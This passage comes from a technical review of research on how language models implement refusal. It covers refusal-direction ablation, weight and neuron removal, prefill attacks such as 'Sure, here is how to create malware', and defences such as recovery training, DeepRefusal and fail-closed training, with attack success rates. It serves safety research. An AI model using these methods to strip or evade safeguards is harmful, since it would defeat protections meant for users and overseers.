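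Kazei also found that directions computed from the difference between refusals and wrong answers had cosine similarities of only 0.09 to 0.27 with directions tied to the opening words. The directions tied to the opening words changed the first token with smaller pushes, so choosing a direction by its effect on the first token will tend to favour directions close to the output. This bias is probably weaker in Arditi and colleagues' work, because all their candidates were differences in means.

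They also checked whether their edit simply blocks refusal phrases. They asked the edited Llama-3-8B to repeat a standard refusal sentence, and it did. This is a single example, and repeating a refusal is different from refusing a request, but it shows that the model could still produce the words.

### What the scoring adds

Scoring by refusal phrases makes interventions look more alike than they are, because any change that removes the phrases counts as a success. In an example from Arditi and colleagues, an edited Llama-3-70B was asked for proof that the Earth is flat and explained that it is round, which a phrase count would treat as compliance. The opposite error also occurs, as when an edited Qwen-72B opened with a refusal and then gave harmful advice.

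In Llama-3-8B, 99% of responses to harmful instructions contained no refusal phrase after ablation, but a classifier judged only 85% to be unsafe. Phrase counting therefore overstated the effect by about 14 percentage points, which is small compared with the rise in unsafe responses from 3% to 85%. The error may be larger in Wei and colleagues' results, because some of their edits damaged the model more and they had no second score to check against.

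Some later studies build a link between directions and weights into their definitions. Chu, Sun and Weng (2026), in *From Detection to Refusal*, describe a circuit of "harmful detection heads", "safety neurons" and "refusal heads" in six models. They computed refusal directions from complete responses, then selected the neurons and refusal heads whose outputs aligned most strongly with those directions. Because these components were selected for their alignment, that alignment isn't evidence that the direction and weight findings have a common mechanism.

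The detection heads are better evidence, because Chu and colleagues selected them without using the direction. They compared pairs of prompts that differed in one harmful word and looked for heads that attended more to that word. Removing these heads weakened the refusal heads' output along the direction more than removing random heads did. Amplifying all three groups of components also raised the average share of safe responses under attack from 43.2% to 69.7%, as judged by a separate classifier. These results support a connection between some components and the direction, though they don't show that the components are the same weights Wei and colleagues found.

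A harm classifier solves the scoring problem, but it can't show whether a direction matters after the first word, since a token-shallow model may give a fully harmful answer once its opening has changed. Prefilling the same compliant opening in an intact model and in one with the direction ablated could test this. Because the openings would match, any difference in how often the models give harmful answers would have to come from the direction's effect after the opening. Llama-2-7B-Chat would be a good model to try, because it kept some of its caution even after forty harmful tokens. If ablation removed most of that caution, the direction would affect more than the opening.

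## The argument for a common cause in repeated refusal openings

Labunets traces the refusal direction to a habit in the training data, where refusals of very different requests start with the same words. The argument has five steps:

1. The refusals in training data repeat a few openings, such as "I cannot".
2. A model learns most from the first tokens of each refusal.
3. Because those tokens are the same, refusals of burglary, malware and hate speech all push the activations in nearly the same direction.
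4. Training therefore produces a refusal feature with very few dimensions.
5. Removing a single vector then removes most of the model's ability to refuse.

If the argument is right, familiar refusal openings cause both token-shallow alignment and the refusal direction. Such an opening makes the rest of the refusal easy to predict, and *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* argues that the model learns little from predictable tokens.

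### How one refusal pushes the activations

Labunets starts with h, the residual-stream vector after the last layer, just before the first token of the response. Each token k in the vocabulary has its own vector w_k, and the model scores the token by taking the dot product of h and w_k and adding a constant. Let r be the first token of a refusal in the training data, such as "I", and let p be the model's current probabilities. The loss on that token is −log p(r), and its gradient with respect to h is

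g = −w_r + Wp,

where W is the matrix whose columns are the token vectors. Wp is therefore the average of all the token vectors, weighted by how likely the model thinks each token is. Training moves h against the gradient, towards w_r and away from that average.

The average includes w_r itself. Separating it out gives

g = −(1 − p(r)) (w_r − a),

where a is the weighted average of the vectors for every token except r. The factor 1 − p(r) shrinks the push as the model learns the opening, and w_r − a sets its direction. Every refusal that begins with "I" has the same w_r, but a depends on the request. For the burglary request the model might otherwise have begun with "First", and for a malware request with "import". The pushes line up only if w_r outweighs these differences, a condition that Labunets also states.

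### Counting openings

To measure repetition, Labunets puts N refusals into a matrix E, with one row for each refusal and one column for each token in the vocabulary. A row has a 1 in the column of the refusal's first token and 0 everywhere else. Any two rows are either identical or perpendicular, so the matrix splits into one piece per opening, and an opening that occurs c times gives a piece of strength √c. The squared strengths add up to N, so the stable rank is

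sr(E) = N / c_max = 1 / f_max,

where c_max is the number of refusals with the commonest first token and f_max is their share of the total. If 90 of 100 refusals start with the same token, the stable rank is 1.11. If ten openings are equally common, it is 10.

If 90 of 100 refusals start with "I", the stable rank is still 1.11 even when the other ten each start differently. Varying the wording after the first token doesn't change it either, since "I cannot", "I'm sorry" and "I won't" all start with "I".

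The gradients can have a different stable rank from E. Stacked into a matrix, they are

G = (P − E)Wᵀ,

where each row of P contains the model's predictions for one request. P adds variation of its own, and W can reduce variation by giving similar vectors to different openings.

The gradients also have to travel back to the middle layers, where ablation works best. Labunets proves that multiplying by a matrix changes the stable rank by a factor of at most κ², where κ is the ratio of the most to the least that the matrix stretches any vector. This guarantees very little over several layers, since if κ were 2 at each of eight layers, the stable rank could change by a factor of up to 65,536. The proof also treats each layer as the same matrix for every prompt, although attention makes a real layer's effect depend on the prompt.

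Labunets acknowledges both limitations and measures the change directly in OLMo-2 1B, a small open model with 16 layers, using the same 80 harmful prompts while varying the number of different first tokens in the target refusals from 1 to 16. The stable rank of the gradients generally rose with the number of openings, and it was 1.9 to 2.5 times as high at layer 7 as at the last layer. Some of the variety in the openings therefore reaches the middle of this model.

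### Whether refusals are that repetitive

Refusal data are more repetitive than other training data, but the difference varies by dataset. In *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured the share of two-token sequences that were distinct in each set of responses. It was 20.5% for general responses, 15.2% for the safety dataset WildGuardMix, 10.3% for the safety part of the Tulu 3 training mixture and 4.8% for WildJailbreak. These measurements cover whole responses, so they don't show that the repetition is in the first token.

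A model's refusals are poor evidence of how refusals open in its training data. Labunets selected WildJailbreak prompts whose refusals in the dataset began with up to 16 different tokens, and found that OLMo-2's refusals of the same prompts began in far fewer ways. A model's refusals can be this uniform even when its training data is not. Suppose that 40% of training refusals start with "I" and 4% with each of 15 other tokens. A model that learns these proportions exactly but always picks the most likely token will start every refusal with "I". The stable rank would be 1 for its outputs and 2.5 for the data.

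### Whether different refusals push the same way

In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) compared the gradient from one refusal with the average gradient from a set of 256, using four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The overlap between the gradients' main output directions was 0.75 to 0.94, where 1 means that the larger set of directions contains the smaller one.

Part of this similarity may be automatic. For any weight matrix, the rank of the gradient from one example can't exceed the number of tokens it contains, so a short refusal always produces few directions. The average gradient over 256 refusals can have many more, and a large set of directions easily contains a small one. Comparing with single examples unrelated to safety would show how much of the overlap is specific to refusals.

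The overlap could also come from something other than the opening, because Zhang and colleagues did not vary the openings systematically. A general-purpose refusal they print starts with "Sorry", while Llama-2-7B-Chat, which nearly always starts with "I", wrote the refusals in the larger set. If the two gradients are similar despite these different openings, the similarity may come from the decision to refuse or from later words such as "can't".

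### Comparing training updates with the refusal direction

Labunets's main evidence links the activation changes caused by training on individual refusals to the refusal direction in the aligned version of OLMo-2 1B. For each of 60 harmful prompts, Labunets applied one tiny training step on the first token of a refusal, recorded how the activations changed, and then restored the weights. These changes form one matrix. A second matrix contains the *refusal residuals*, the activations on each harmful prompt minus the mean activation on harmless prompts. The average of these residuals is the refusal direction.

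At layer 7, training steps on refusals moved the activations along the refusal direction on average, while steps on harmful answers or random English words moved them the opposite way. The strongest axis of the updates had an average cosine similarity of 0.56 with the refusal direction across seven datasets. Two random directions in this model's 2,048 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so 0.56 is far above chance, although it still corresponds to an angle of 56 degrees.

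The two matrices also had similar stable ranks, about 1 to 3 out of a possible 60. Labunets then removed the averages and compared the directions in which individual prompts varied. At the last layer, these directions matched the residuals better for refusals than for harmful answers or random words. At layer 7, the match was weaker and depended more on the dataset than on whether the target was a refusal, so the first-token account explains the average direction at that layer better than the variation around it.

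These results are weaker evidence about where the direction came from than they may seem, because Labunets measured the updates in a model that already had one. If a direction raises the probability of "I", a training step that makes "I" more likely will tend to move the activations along it, whatever its origin. A stronger test would repeat the measurements in the base model and check whether they predict the direction that later training produces.

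The matching stable ranks add little to the argument, since a large average is enough to make a stable rank low. If a set of vectors has an average of length m, and the vectors lie at a mean squared distance of s² from that average, their stable rank is at most 1 + s²/m². When s equals m, for example, the stable rank is at most 2. Any two groups of prompts with well-separated averages will therefore produce residuals of low stable rank, even groups unrelated to refusal, such as recipes and chemistry problems.

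Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on mixtures with different shares of safety examples to see how training data affects the activations. They tracked one of the main directions in which the activations vary. Its cosine similarity with the same direction in a model trained without safety data fell to 0.85 when 40% of the examples were safety data, and to 0.75 when all of them were. They attribute this change to repetitive refusals, but they varied the number of refusals, not how repetitive they were, so learning to refuse at all could have had the same effect.

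### Changing the openings

Labunets ran two experiments on variety in refusal openings. The first left the model unchanged and compared nine sets of 80 harmful prompts, all of which the model refused. The sets differed in how many different first tokens appeared in the dataset's refusals. In sets with more openings, the residuals had a higher stable rank, and ablating the set's own refusal direction reduced refusal slightly less.

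However, the sets also contained different prompts. If refusals in the dataset tended to open differently for different kinds of request, sets with more openings would also contain more kinds of request. Joad and colleagues found that the refusal directions for different kinds of request are only partly aligned. The mixture of requests could therefore explain the result even if the openings had no effect.

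The second experiment is better because the prompts stayed the same. Labunets took 40 harmless chemistry questions that the aligned model normally answers and fine-tuned it to refuse them with 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 openings, each used about equally often. The formula for E gives these targets stable ranks of about 1, 4, 8, 10 and 13. To compare models that refused about equally often, Labunets used each model's first checkpoint that refused at least 60% of the questions.

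With more openings, the residuals had a higher stable rank and ablation removed fewer refusals. Labunets also followed two of the models throughout training. The largest drop in refusal at any point was 55 percentage points with 8 openings and 37.5 with 16. On 40 questions, that is 22 and 15 fewer refusals, a difference of only seven questions in one small model.

Several features of the experiment make the cause uncertain:

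- **Starting point.** The model already refused harmful requests. When it learned to refuse chemistry questions with a familiar opening, it may have reused its existing refusal direction. Unusual openings may have forced it to learn something new.
- **Training time.** The models needed different numbers of steps to reach the same refusal rate, so they differed in more than their openings.
- **Test prompts.** Labunets computed each direction from the same questions used to test it. A direction from one set of questions might work less well on others.

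The effect of ablation also changed during training, peaking around the time the model first reached its highest refusal rate and then fading. Repetition alone doesn't explain this change, because the openings in the data stayed the same.

### When refusals become easy to remove

The public checkpoints of OLMo-2 1B show when in training ablation starts to reduce refusal. The model went through supervised fine-tuning, then preference training, then two stages of reinforcement learning. Labunets found that the base model rarely refused and that ablation had almost no effect on it. After supervised fine-tuning, the model refused nearly all of 60 harmful prompts. Ablation reduced refusal at this checkpoint and reduced it much more at the later ones.

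This order fits the argument poorly, because Labunets's derivation covers supervised fine-tuning and not the later methods. The stable ranks were also largely the same at every checkpoint after the base model, so stable rank can't explain why ablation became more effective. As Labunets points out, the stages differ in data, objectives and length, so comparing them can't identify the cause.

*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found a similar gap in two aligned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, one with only supervised fine-tuning and the other Meta's finished Instruct model. The table shows how often each model's responses to 100 harmful prompts began with a refusal phrase.

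| Model | No intervention | Its own direction ablated | The base model's direction ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 21% | 17% | 17% |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 99% | 79% | 99% |
| Instruct | 98% | 1% | 95% |

The fine-tuned model refused as often as the Instruct model, but removing its own refusal direction left most of its refusals intact. Supervised training on refusals can therefore produce reliable refusal that is not easy to remove with one vector. The two models come from different developers and were trained on different data, so something other than the type of training could explain the gap.

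### What base models already have

The table also suggests that alignment creates a new refusal direction. The base model's direction had a very low cosine similarity with both aligned models' directions, and ablating it hardly affected either aligned model. Under the same method, directions for true and false statements stayed nearly unchanged through alignment, so the refusal result is not due to a general failure to match directions across models.

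But ablation is a poor way to look for a refusal direction in a model that seldom refuses, because there is little refusal to remove. Adding the direction is more informative. Adding the base model's own direction to its activations on harmless prompts raised refusals from 1% to 59%. The same direction raised refusals from 1% to 85% in the fine-tuned model, but only from 0% to 8% in the Instruct model. Before alignment, then, Llama-3.1-8B already had a direction that could produce refusals, and it still worked after at least one form of training. The paper also cites work by Kissane and colleagues in which an aligned model's refusal direction worked in its base model.

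Some base models may have learned to refuse from chatbot conversations in their pretraining data, but that can't explain refusals by Pythia 12B, because EleutherAI trained it on the Pile, a text collection from 2020. In the discussion of *base llms refuse too*, a post on the forum LessWrong, its author reports that Pythia 12B refuses 13% of harmful requests when the prompt marks the user and assistant turns, but warns that the model often outputs nonsense.

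Base models also contain neurons that respond to harmful prompts. Kazemi and colleagues identified single neurons that control refusal in four aligned Qwen3 models, then examined the same neurons in the base models. There, the neurons already largely separated harmful prompts from harmless ones. In three of the base models, they responded to harmful words in the request itself, such as "bomb". In the fourth, they responded to the first tokens of the continuation. In the aligned models, they responded at the tokens that mark the start of the assistant's turn. Kazemi and colleagues conclude that alignment connected these neurons to refusal and changed when they respond.

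In *SafeEvo*, Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) searched base models for small circuits that produce refusals. They gave every output of the MLP matrices an on–off switch, then trained the switches so that the chosen outputs would refuse harmful requests and the rest of the model would comply. The circuits contained less than 1% of these outputs. On one dataset of harmful requests, the base version of Llama-3-8B refused 48%, the circuit alone refused all, and the model without the circuit refused none. On HarmBench, removing the circuit raised the attack success rate from 48% to 91%, much more than removing the same number of random outputs did.

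The 100% refusal rate is weaker evidence than the effect of removal, because training the switches on refusals is itself a way to teach refusal, and a circuit that refuses everything would also score 100% on harmful requests. Separate searches of the same model found circuits that overlapped by only 26% on average, so a base model contains many sets of parts from which a search can assemble a refusal circuit.

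*Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) gives the best indication of what base models lack. When a response began with the words "I sorry", a base model refused unsafe and safe requests alike, including a request for help stopping a Python process. When "Okay" started a new paragraph, its refusals became more selective, closer to those of aligned models, and only 0.2% of its responses to unsafe requests were harmful, compared with 42.4% when "Okay" was on the same line. So this base model could write refusals and could tell harmful requests from harmless ones, but whether it combined these abilities depended on an incidental formatting detail.

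### Connecting a detector to a response

These results suggest that alignment connects an existing detector of harm to an existing way of responding. A simplified layer shows how training on the first token could do this. Let x be a vector with information about the request, and let a matrix M turn x into an output that goes straight to the last layer. With a learning rate of η, one refusal changes M by

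η(1 − p(r)) (w_r − a) xᵀ.

If the vector a hardly varies from one request to another, the weight changes from many refusals add up to a rank-one change, a multiple of (w_r − a)zᵀ, where z is a weighted average of the inputs. This change makes the layer push the activations towards "I" when its input resembles z.

At first, z includes features that all requests share. But answers to harmless requests begin with other tokens, so training on these requests counteracts the push wherever their features overlap with z. The remaining push depends mainly on the features that distinguish harmful requests. For example, training can use a neuron that already responds to "bomb".

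On this account, a direction can become functional during fine-tuning even though the detector and the response already existed. Labunets's argument would then explain why the connection is narrow, but not how the model came to recognise harm. Yu, Huang and colleagues found that training can make good use of existing parts but doesn't depend on them. When they let safety training change only the circuit they had found in Llama-3-8B, the attack success rate on HarmBench fell from 50% to an average of 5.5%. When they let it change only the same number of randomly chosen parts, the rate fell to 20.3%, so training can also build much of the connection elsewhere.

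Evidence from other languages supports the idea that the direction is more than a preference for a particular word. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) reports that models use the same refusal direction across languages, although the tokens that open a refusal differ. If the direction were simply w_r for the English "I", it should not work for refusals that begin with a Chinese or Thai word. A model could still have learned the direction mostly from English refusals and later linked openings in other languages to it.

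In the simplified layer, the change (w_r − a)zᵀ has rank one but normally alters almost every entry of M. Repeated openings could therefore help explain why Wei and colleagues could disable refusal by removing a few ranks, but not why deleting about 3% of the entries also worked. Labunets did not test whether varied openings make refusal less dependent on a small set of weights.

Finally, the calculation casts doubt on whether more varied openings would protect a model after large-scale training. Suppose that developers use ten openings equally often but assign them to requests at random. The stable rank of E would be 10. But each opening would go with the same mixture of requests, so z would be about the same for all ten, and the combined change would be close to

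(w̄ − a)zᵀ,

where w̄ is the average of the ten token vectors. This still has rank one. The model would learn to make all ten openings more likely whenever it detected harm, and ablating one direction could still block them all.

In Labunets's experiment, the model may have avoided this outcome by memorising which opening went with which of the 40 questions, which it could not do for requests it had never seen. To give refusal several directions that carry over to new requests, developers might have to make the opening depend on the kind of request, with one set of openings for burglary and another for malware. An experiment could compare this with assigning openings at random, using the same requests and the same number of openings, and test ablation on new requests. If refusal became harder to ablate only when the opening depended on the kind of request, varying the openings would not be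 enough to protect the model.

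## Training changes that target one weakness and their effect on the others

If the weaknesses in refusal share a mechanism or a cause, training a model against one should also help against the others. Several groups have tested parts of this, mostly incidentally, by measuring more than one attack on models they were trying to make safer.

Extra training on refusals, even if it targets only one weakness, may also reduce the other by making the model more cautious. A model that refuses more of everything will resist several attacks at once. The fairest comparison is therefore with a copy of the model that received the same amount of ordinary refusal training. It also helps to know how often each copy refuses harmless requests.

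### Recovering from a harmful opening

Qi and colleagues propose a remedy for token-shallow alignment that is usually called *recovery training*. They give the model a harmful request and the beginning of a harmful answer, then train it to stop and refuse. For the burglary request, the model might see two dozen tokens of instructions and learn to continue with "I cannot fulfill your request". Qi and colleagues report that this training also made models more robust to adversarial suffixes and repeated sampling, two attacks that work by getting past the usual opening refusal.

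Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, tested recovery training against directional ablation as well. Their version uses harmful openings of 20 to 25 tokens and minimises

0.2 · [−log p(refusal | request, harmful opening)] + 0.8 · [−log p(usual response | request)],

where the usual response is a refusal for a harmful request and an answer for a harmless one. The loss leaves out the harmful opening itself, so the model doesn't learn to write it. After training, they computed a new refusal direction for each model and ablated it. The table shows attack success rates.

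| Model | Training | Prefill | Ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | None added | 86.8% | 92.5% |
| | Ordinary refusals | 82.7% | 83.5% |
| | Recovery | 3.0% | 77.7% |
| Llama-2-7B | None added | 30.1% | 90.4% |
| | Ordinary refusals | 64.5% | 73.3% |
| | Recovery | 0.2% | 80.6% |
| Gemma-7B | None added | 17.5% | 78.9% |
| | Ordinary refusals | 10.0% | 77.5% |
| | Recovery | 0.2% | 77.4% |

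Recovery training almost eliminated the weakness to prefills, but it protected against ablation no better overall than ordinary refusal training did. Removing one direction still disabled most refusals in all three models. These models resemble the invented model that can refuse at any point in a response, but only through one direction. This combination shouldn't occur if the two weaknesses come from a single mechanism.

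Latent adversarial training gave the same pattern in Llama-3-8B. It reduced the success rate of prefills to 0%, but ablation still worked on 91% of requests, even though the method teaches a model to resist disturbances to its activations.

By contrast, Coalson and Hong found that ablating the difference in means worked on only 2.0% of requests in their recovery-trained Llama-3-8B, down from 92.0% in the original model. The success rate fell from 66.5% to 1.0% in Llama-2-7B and from 91.0% to 1.5% in Gemma-2-2B, but only from 60.0% to 42.5% in Gemma-2-9B.

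The two groups trained their models differently. Xie and colleagues trained small add-on matrices for a single pass through their own data, while Coalson and Hong used released models or the original code and recommended settings. The resulting models also differed in how readily they refused harmless requests. XSTest is a set of harmless requests that look harmful, such as questions about how to "kill" a computer process. Coalson and Hong measured how many of 50 such requests each model answered:

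| Model | XSTest requests answered, original | XSTest requests answered, after recovery training | Ablation success after recovery training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 72% | 30% | 1.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 98% | 26% | 2.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 98% | 40% | 1.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 100% | 100% | 42.5% |

Ablation stopped working in the three models that had come to refuse much more readily. It still worked in the fourth model, which had not, and in Xie and colleagues' recovery-trained Llama-3-8B, which refused only 20% of prompts on a similar test. Five models are too few to be sure, but greater caution seems more likely to explain this than a shared mechanism. A model that now refuses at superficial signs of danger would also refuse many harmless requests, and the difference between its activations on harmful and harmless prompts might not capture what triggers refusal.

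Results on Gemma-2-9B also provide direct evidence that recovery training can leave a model dependent on one direction. An attack that scrambles the word order of a request succeeded 82% of the time both before and after recovery training. In the trained model, the attack reduced activation along the refusal direction by 96.4%. When Coalson and Hong restored the lost activation, the attack never succeeded. When they added a random vector of the same size instead, it still succeeded 80% of the time.

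### Refusing after an overview

Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, tried to protect the refusal direction by training models to give longer refusals. They suspected that short, formulaic refusals leave a concentrated trace in the activations, which makes refusal easy to remove. They had GPT-4o respond to each of 4,289 harmful requests with a neutral overview of the topic, an explicit refusal and an ethical reason. For example, a response to a question about phishing starts by explaining what email spoofing is. They then fine-tuned three chat models on these *extended refusals* and 5,711 ordinary examples.

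The attack on each model ablated whichever of many candidate directions reduced refusal most without making more than 30% of responses incoherent. The table shows how the models scored on 550 harmful questions after ablation.

| Model | Refusal, ordinary model | Refusal, extended refusals | Coherent responses, extended refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 20.7% | 92.7% | 89.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 15.1% | 90.9% | 98.7% |
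| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 13.6% | 96.7% | 96.2% |

The new training reduced general ability only slightly, lowering scores on the knowledge test MMLU by 0.6 to 1.3 points. Ablating the direction afterwards lowered them by another 4.6 points in Llama-2-7B and 5.2 in Qwen2.5-1.5B. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, also rose in Qwen2.5-1.5B, from 26.7 to 49.5. Abu Shairah and colleagues conclude that refusal had become more entangled with the models' other abilities.

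This result would be expected if repeated openings caused both weaknesses. Extended refusals open with the topic of the request, so different kinds of request get different openings. Labunets's experiment with varied openings used harmless chemistry questions and tested on the same questions it used for training, whereas this one used harmful requests and a separate test set.

But training on extended refusals may simply have moved the decision to refuse to a later position. Abu Shairah and colleagues looked for the refusal direction in activations on the prompt. An ordinary model is about to refuse at the end of the prompt, so the direction is strong there. A model trained on extended refusals is about to write an overview, and the refusal direction may not become strong until the overview is nearly finished. Ablation removes the chosen direction at every position, so this explanation works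 only if the later refusal uses a different direction from the one found in the prompt. Something similar may have happened in GPT-OSS-20B, the reasoning model in which the direction from the end of the prompt hardly affected refusal. A good test would be to ablate a direction taken from activations just before "I'm sorry". If refusal collapsed, extended refusals would have hidden the weakness without removing it.

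Abu Shairah and colleagues base their explanation on the distance between a model's average activations for harmful and for harmless prompts. Ablation reduced this distance by 37.8% in the ordinary Qwen2.5-1.5B but by only 13.4% in the version trained on extended refusals. The Llama-2-7B results fit this explanation less well. After ablation, the distance was 83 in the ordinary model, which mostly complied, and 61 in the extended-refusal model, which mostly refused. The distances may be on different scales in the two models, but a large distance isn't enough to produce refusals.

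The scoring may also favour extended refusals. A judge model labelled each response as safe or unsafe, and the refusal score is the share it labelled safe. A response containing only the neutral overview would probably count as a refusal. A developer might accept such a response, but it would not show that the mechanism for refusing still worked.

These models could plausibly resist prefills too, because they have learned to refuse after text that doesn't sound like a refusal. But that text is always harmless in training, so they might still fail to refuse when the prefill gives the first step of instructions for a burglary.

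### Removing the direction during training

Xie and colleagues developed DeepRefusal, which adds random ablation to recovery training. In each training pass, each layer is selected with probability p, and each token position within a selected layer is ablated with probability p. With p at 0.5, the activation at a given layer and position loses its component along the refusal direction a quarter of the time. The model still has to produce the refusal, so it learns to rebuild the refusal from whatever remains.

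In Llama-3-8B, each kind of training repaired the weakness it targeted and did almost nothing for the other. When the model was trained without harmful openings, no ablations succeeded, but 83.7% of prefills still did, about the same as after ordinary refusal training. After recovery training alone, 3.0% of prefills and 77.7% of ablations succeeded. Using both kinds of training lowered these rates to 0.4% and 0.2%, but that result can't show whether one repair helps with the other weakness, because the model was trained against both.

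This is the strongest evidence in the literature that the two weaknesses have different mechanisms, at least in Llama-3-8B. The experiments all used the same model, requests and scoring. Two runs of the full method with the same settings gave ablation success rates of 0.2% and 3.3%, so differences of a few percentage points mean little, but differences of about 80 points are far too large to be noise. It is unclear why about 76% of both prefills and ablations succeeded when Xie and colleagues recalculated the direction during training, since they describe no other change to the method.

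Their results for different values of p also show that a model can learn to refuse along a new direction while remaining just as fragile. They ablated both the original model's direction and one computed afresh from the trained Llama-3-8B:

| p | Original direction ablated | New direction ablated | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.6% | 77.7% | 20.0% |
| 0.1 | 56.6% | 79.7% | 22.0% |
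| 0.3 | 11.1% | 73.5% | 23.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.4% | 3.3% | 28.5% |
| 1 | 0.2% | 0.0% | 49.5% |

At 0.3, the model hardly depended on its original direction any more, but ablating its new one still worked on 73.5% of requests, so training had only moved the weakness. The same happened to a lesser extent with Llama-2-7B at 0.5, where ablating the original direction worked on 0.0% of requests and ablating the new one worked on 36.9%.

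Ablation can also fail because the search missed a direction that still matters. Llama-3-8B was trained with circuit breakers, a method that disrupts a model's internal states when it processes harmful content. After this training, ablating a newly computed direction worked on only 1.2% of requests, while ablating the original direction worked on 48.0%. A low success rate for ablation is therefore convincing only if the experimenters looked for directions in several ways.

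Coalson and Hong tested DeepRefusal against ablation. In their DeepRefusal version of Llama-3-8B, ablating the difference-in-means direction worked on 16.0% of requests, and ablating a direction found by optimisation worked on 37.5%. Ablation worked on more than 90% in the original model, so this is a large improvement, but it is much less protection than Xie and colleagues reported.

### Training several directions in turn

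Coalson and Hong suspected that protecting one direction would leave a model with a single point of failure. Their *fail-closed* training proceeds in rounds:

1. Use optimisation to find a direction whose removal disables refusal.
2. Ablate that direction and all those found in earlier rounds, at every layer and token position.
3. Train the model to refuse harmful requests anyway, and penalise it for departing from the original model's predictions on harmless ones.
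4. Repeat, for up to ten rounds.

Step 2 makes a large difference. Ablating all ten directions together in the trained Llama-3-8B raised the attack success rate from 0% to only 1%. In a version trained by ablating only the newest direction in each round, the rate rose to 97%. Several directions could also produce refusals on their own. Adding any one of three made the fail-closed model comply with fewer than 10% of harmless requests.

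The redundancy was incomplete, as a new optimisation-based search found another direction whose removal made the fail-closed Llama-3-8B comply with 17.0% of harmful requests. The figure was at most 1.5% in the other three models tested this way. The Llama model also hardly activated the last five directions from its own training, which Coalson and Hong take as a sign that later rounds may have encouraged mechanisms that no single direction can capture.

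The training made the model only slightly less useful. The fail-closed Llama-3-8B answered 92% of the XSTest requests, compared with 98% for the original and 26% for the recovery-trained version, so greater caution is not a good explanation for its resistance to ablation.

Coalson and Hong tested fail-closed training against prefill attacks by supplying the first 5 to 25 tokens of an agreeable opening, such as "Sure, here is how to create malware". The training reduced the attacks' average success rate across five models from 49.6% to 21.7%. After training, the rate was at most 5.5% in Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-14B, but Llama-3-8B resisted poorly, with rates of 83.5% to 87.5%.

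So two groups, using different methods, protected the refusal direction in Llama-3-8B but left the model as open to prefills as before. The results for the other models could mean that the two weaknesses are more closely connected in some models than in others. But Coalson and Hong reported prefill results only for the original models and the fail-closed ones, so ordinary training on the same 5,000 refusals might have helped as much. The prefills were also fairly mild, since they contained only an agreement to help and no instructions.

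Fail-closed training did help protect refusals against weight deletion. Coalson and Hong used Wei and colleagues' procedure to find weight entries that matter for refusals but not for general tasks, then deleted them at many thresholds. In three of the four original models, deletion raised the attack success rate to at least 85% while reducing accuracy by less than 8%. The fail-closed models lost about 19% in accuracy before they reached the same rate. For Llama-3-8B, the success rate reached only 78% even after accuracy fell by nearly 25%.

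If these losses are in percentage points, the fail-closed Llama-3-8B's score on these six tasks fell from 61% to about 36%, which is roughly chance. By then the deletions had destroyed general ability along with refusal, so the safety-critical region was no longer separable in Wei and colleagues' sense.

This is the clearest case of a change that targets one weakness and also reduces the other. The result is consistent with the algebra, since ablating a direction is equivalent to editing the weights, and the highest-scoring weights may be those that write the refusal direction. A model with several refusal directions would need more of its weights to write them. But there was no comparison with ordinary refusal training, so a general strengthening of refusal could account for part of the improvement. The test counted refusal phrases, so it can't distinguish a harmful answer from a damaged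 one.

### Disabling neurons during training

In *NeuronGuard*, Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea to neurons. They trained a simple classifier on each layer's activations to separate harmful from harmless requests, and treated the 5% of neurons in each layer with the largest classifier weights as safety-critical. They set these neurons to zero and trained the model to refuse without them, while keeping its predictions close to those it made with all its neurons. They reselected the neurons every 200 training steps.

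The main test was an attack that disables safety neurons in the finished model. NeuronGuard reduced the attack's success rate from 89% to 4% in Llama-3.1-8B, from 83% to 2% in Qwen2.5-7B and from 81% to 2% in Falcon3-7B. When Gao and colleagues used a fixed set of neurons, the rate for Llama-3.1-8B was 29%. As with the refusal direction in DeepRefusal, protecting a fixed target seems to let the model concentrate refusal somewhere else.

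They also offer a proof that their method lowers an upper bound on the attack's success. It assumes that a layer has s safety neurons, that an attacker can exploit each one independently with probability α, and that exploiting any one of them is enough. The attacker then succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − α)^s. If training disables a share ρ of the safety neurons, the proof replaces s with (1 − ρ)s. With 20 neurons, α at 0.05 and ρ at 0.8, the probability falls from 64% to 19%. But the neurons are disabled only during training. All of them are active in the released model, where an attacker can reach them, so the calculation doesn't describe the model people would use, and the experiments are much better evidence than the proof.

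Repeated openings don't force refusal to concentrate in a few neurons. Gao and colleagues trained every refusal towards a fixed template, such as "I'm sorry, but I cannot assist with that request," and refusal still came to depend less on a small set of neurons. If repeated openings do cause the other two weaknesses, a NeuronGuard model should still be easy to defeat with a prefill or by ablating one direction, but the study's six attacks included neither.

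The protection may not extend to every way of removing weights. NeuronGuard chooses neurons that indicate harm, whereas Wei and colleagues chose weight entries that affect refusal. They found that part of a model can contain information about harm even if refusal doesn't depend on that part. Gao and colleagues measured usefulness by accuracy on tasks such as classifying film reviews, which wouldn't reveal whether the model had started refusing harmless requests. Accuracy on those tasks usually fell by 1 to 4 points, though Qwen2.5-7B lost 7 points on school mathematics.

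### What different training methods produce

The methods so far repair a particular weakness, but Nguyen and colleagues asked whether standard training methods already differ in how widely they spread refusal. In addition to the three versions of Llama-3.1-8B described earlier, they trained Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B with the same methods: ordinary fine-tuning, fine-tuning on written reasoning about safety, and preference training.

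They judged the nine resulting models by three criteria: no small group of components should dominate refusal, steering a model towards safety should not damage its general ability, and a developer should be able to correct its safety behaviour with a small local edit. None of the three training methods met all the criteria.

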